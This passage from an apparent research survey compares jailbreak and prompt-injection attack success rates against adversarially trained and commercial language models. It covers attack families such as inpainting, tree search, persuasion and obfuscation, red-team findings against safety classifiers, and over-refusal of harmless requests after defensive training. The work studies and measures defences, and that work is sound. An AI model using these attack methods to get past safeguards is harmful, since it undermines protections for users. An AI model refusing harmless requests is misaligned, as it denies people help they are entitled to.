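MixAT's union rate was no longer low once *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) added a new attack called *inpainting*. In this attack, a different type of language model starts from a harmful answer and generates natural-sounding prompts that might lead to it. The paper's own method, DAT, trains on such prompts with changes added to their embeddings. These are the attack success rates on Llama3-8B for 100 harmful requests.

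| Training | Mean of four other attacks | Inpainting | At least one of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 4.3% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT with some optimized text | 2.5% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts only | 31.3% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 4.5% | 32% | 36% |

MixAT is slightly better than DAT on four of the attacks and far worse on the fifth. The comparison on the fifth favors DAT because DAT trained on prompts from the same generator that produced that attack, so its 36% is not evidence of protection against an attack missing from its training.

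*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) changes the weights of the training examples instead of the attacks. Its method, WARDEN, applies the entropic formula described earlier to individual examples, so that the hardest ones count for more. Added to an embedding-based method on Mistral-7B, WARDEN cut the mean success rate over four attack categories from 44.1% to 20.6%. The most effective category still succeeded 32.5% of the time, so the union rate is at least that high. Putting too much weight on the hardest examples made the model less robust again.

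Adding embedding attacks to training doesn't always improve a model's defences. *SecPO* (2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes for somebody else. After training on fixed attack text, the attack success rate was 1.8%. In six versions that added embedding attacks, it was between 2.2% and 7.0%, and some of those versions also lost general abilities.

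### Results by family on larger models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) provides the best public evidence by attack family for large commercial models. Franco tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. In *tree search*, an attacking model keeps revising its request after reading the replies. In *one-shot persuasion*, the attacking model rewrites the request once. The last row gives the calculated range of possible values for the union rate.

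| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Mean of the two | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| At least one succeeds | 8.5–11.5% | 5.0–5.4% | 8.8–16.4% |

Fable 5 is the most robust under any prior over these two methods. Fable 5.1 has a much higher mean than Opus 4.8, but their union rates could be almost equal if the two attacks on Fable 5.1 mostly succeed on the same requests. Fable 5.1 was also tested against a newer attacking model, which may have raised its rates.

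The ranking depends on what the attacker wants. On cybersecurity requests, the two attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.3% against Fable 5 and 1.2% against Fable 5.1. On requests about psychological manipulation, they succeeded 45.6% of the time against Fable 5.1, the highest rate for any model on any topic. A useful prior would therefore have to cover attackers' aims as well as their methods.

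Results for one family of jailbreaks also transfer poorly between models. Obfuscation was the most successful family on the seven small open models, with a 62.3% success rate. Against Opus 4.8, a set of fixed disguises and templates succeeded in 0.17% of attempts. Different definitions of success explain some of this gap, but probably not all.

### How often real users attempt each family

There is little data on real attackers. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, collected 2.2 million conversations from public chat datasets and hacking events. They count a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if software rates the user's text as toxic, and about 5% of the conversations meet this test. This is a weak proxy, because it includes rude users with no harmful aim and misses polite requests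 for dangerous help. It also doesn't separate the families of jailbreak.

*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) reports separately how often attacks were used and how often they succeeded in a red-teaming challenge, where participants attack a model to find its weaknesses. Impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 51% of the dialogues. Success rates ranged from 9.4% for encoding and obfuscation to 17.2% for the most effective family. Any prior over the seven families would give an overall success rate between those two figures, so an error in the prior would matter little. It would matter much more for Llama-3-8B, where rates ranged from 0% to 64%. Contest participants may also choose different methods from people who want a harmful answer.

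### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refuses everything is perfectly robust but useless. Defenses can harm benign users by making models refuse harmless requests, mainly those that look dangerous. After MixAT training, Llama3-8B answered 85% of simple harmless questions but only 40% of those in XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Before training, it had answered 98% of the XSTest requests. For Zephyr-7B, the XSTest figure after training ranged from 63% to 88% over three runs that differed only in random seed.

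In a similar case, one version of WARDEN reduced the success rate of every measured attack on Llama3-8B to 0%, but the model then answered only 65% of simple harmless questions. Maple and colleagues found that three of their eight systems gave fewer unsafe answers when attacked than when not attacked. They suggest that some systems may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for.

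Refusals also complicate Franco's ranking. Fable 5 replied to only 56% of the attempts, while Opus 4.8 replied to 91%. Among the attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded about equally often against both models, at 9.7% and 10.1%. His test contained only harmful requests, so it doesn't measure how many harmless ones Fable 5 would decline.

Developers can also put a separate classifier around the model to block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic describes a deliberate "safety margin" that blocks some harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic reports fewer false alarms for Fable 5.1 than Fable 5 had at launch. The frequency of unnecessary refusals varies by topic. In cybersecurity coding tests, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more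 harmless ones. On prompts about wellbeing and bias, Anthropic reports very few unnecessary refusals by Fable 5.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that their new system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for an earlier version. The new system was also harder to break.

The prior affects how strict a filter should be. Suppose 100 requests in a million are attacks, and a stricter filter stops 10 more of them but refuses 3,300 more harmless requests. The stricter filter is worth using only if a successful attack does more harm than 330 refusals. That may well be true for help with weapons but not for an insulting joke.

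### Where the comparison with norm balls breaks down

An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 sets a precise limit on changes to a picture, but no comparable rule determines which rewrites of a request count. If a rewrite softens the request enough, the request becomes harmless and answering it is no longer a mistake. Without such a rule, MixAT's union rate describes only seven particular attack programs, and another program from the same families could raise it. Hu and colleagues count any prompt that leads to harmful output, whether or not it rewrites an original request.

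Attackers can also try again. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability 1%, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once 63% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others. Against Fable 5.1, 364 of the 670 tree-search successes that Franco traced came at the first of three steps, and each later step added fewer than the one before.

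Longer efforts can still be worthwhile for an attacker, because one discovery may work on many requests. Red-teamers testing an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries, or about one per 53,000. Against a later design, they found two in 226,000. One of those two, which took 100 hours of work, got detailed answers to all eight test questions. A success rate per request counts this as eight successes, although the attacker could reuse the method on many other questions.

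A fixed list of attacks can't measure this kind of learning. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), a defense reduced the success rate of fixed templates against the model Qwen3-8B from 62.6% to 0%. The researchers therefore also trained a new attacker from scratch against each defended model, using 15 harmful requests for training and 85 others for testing.
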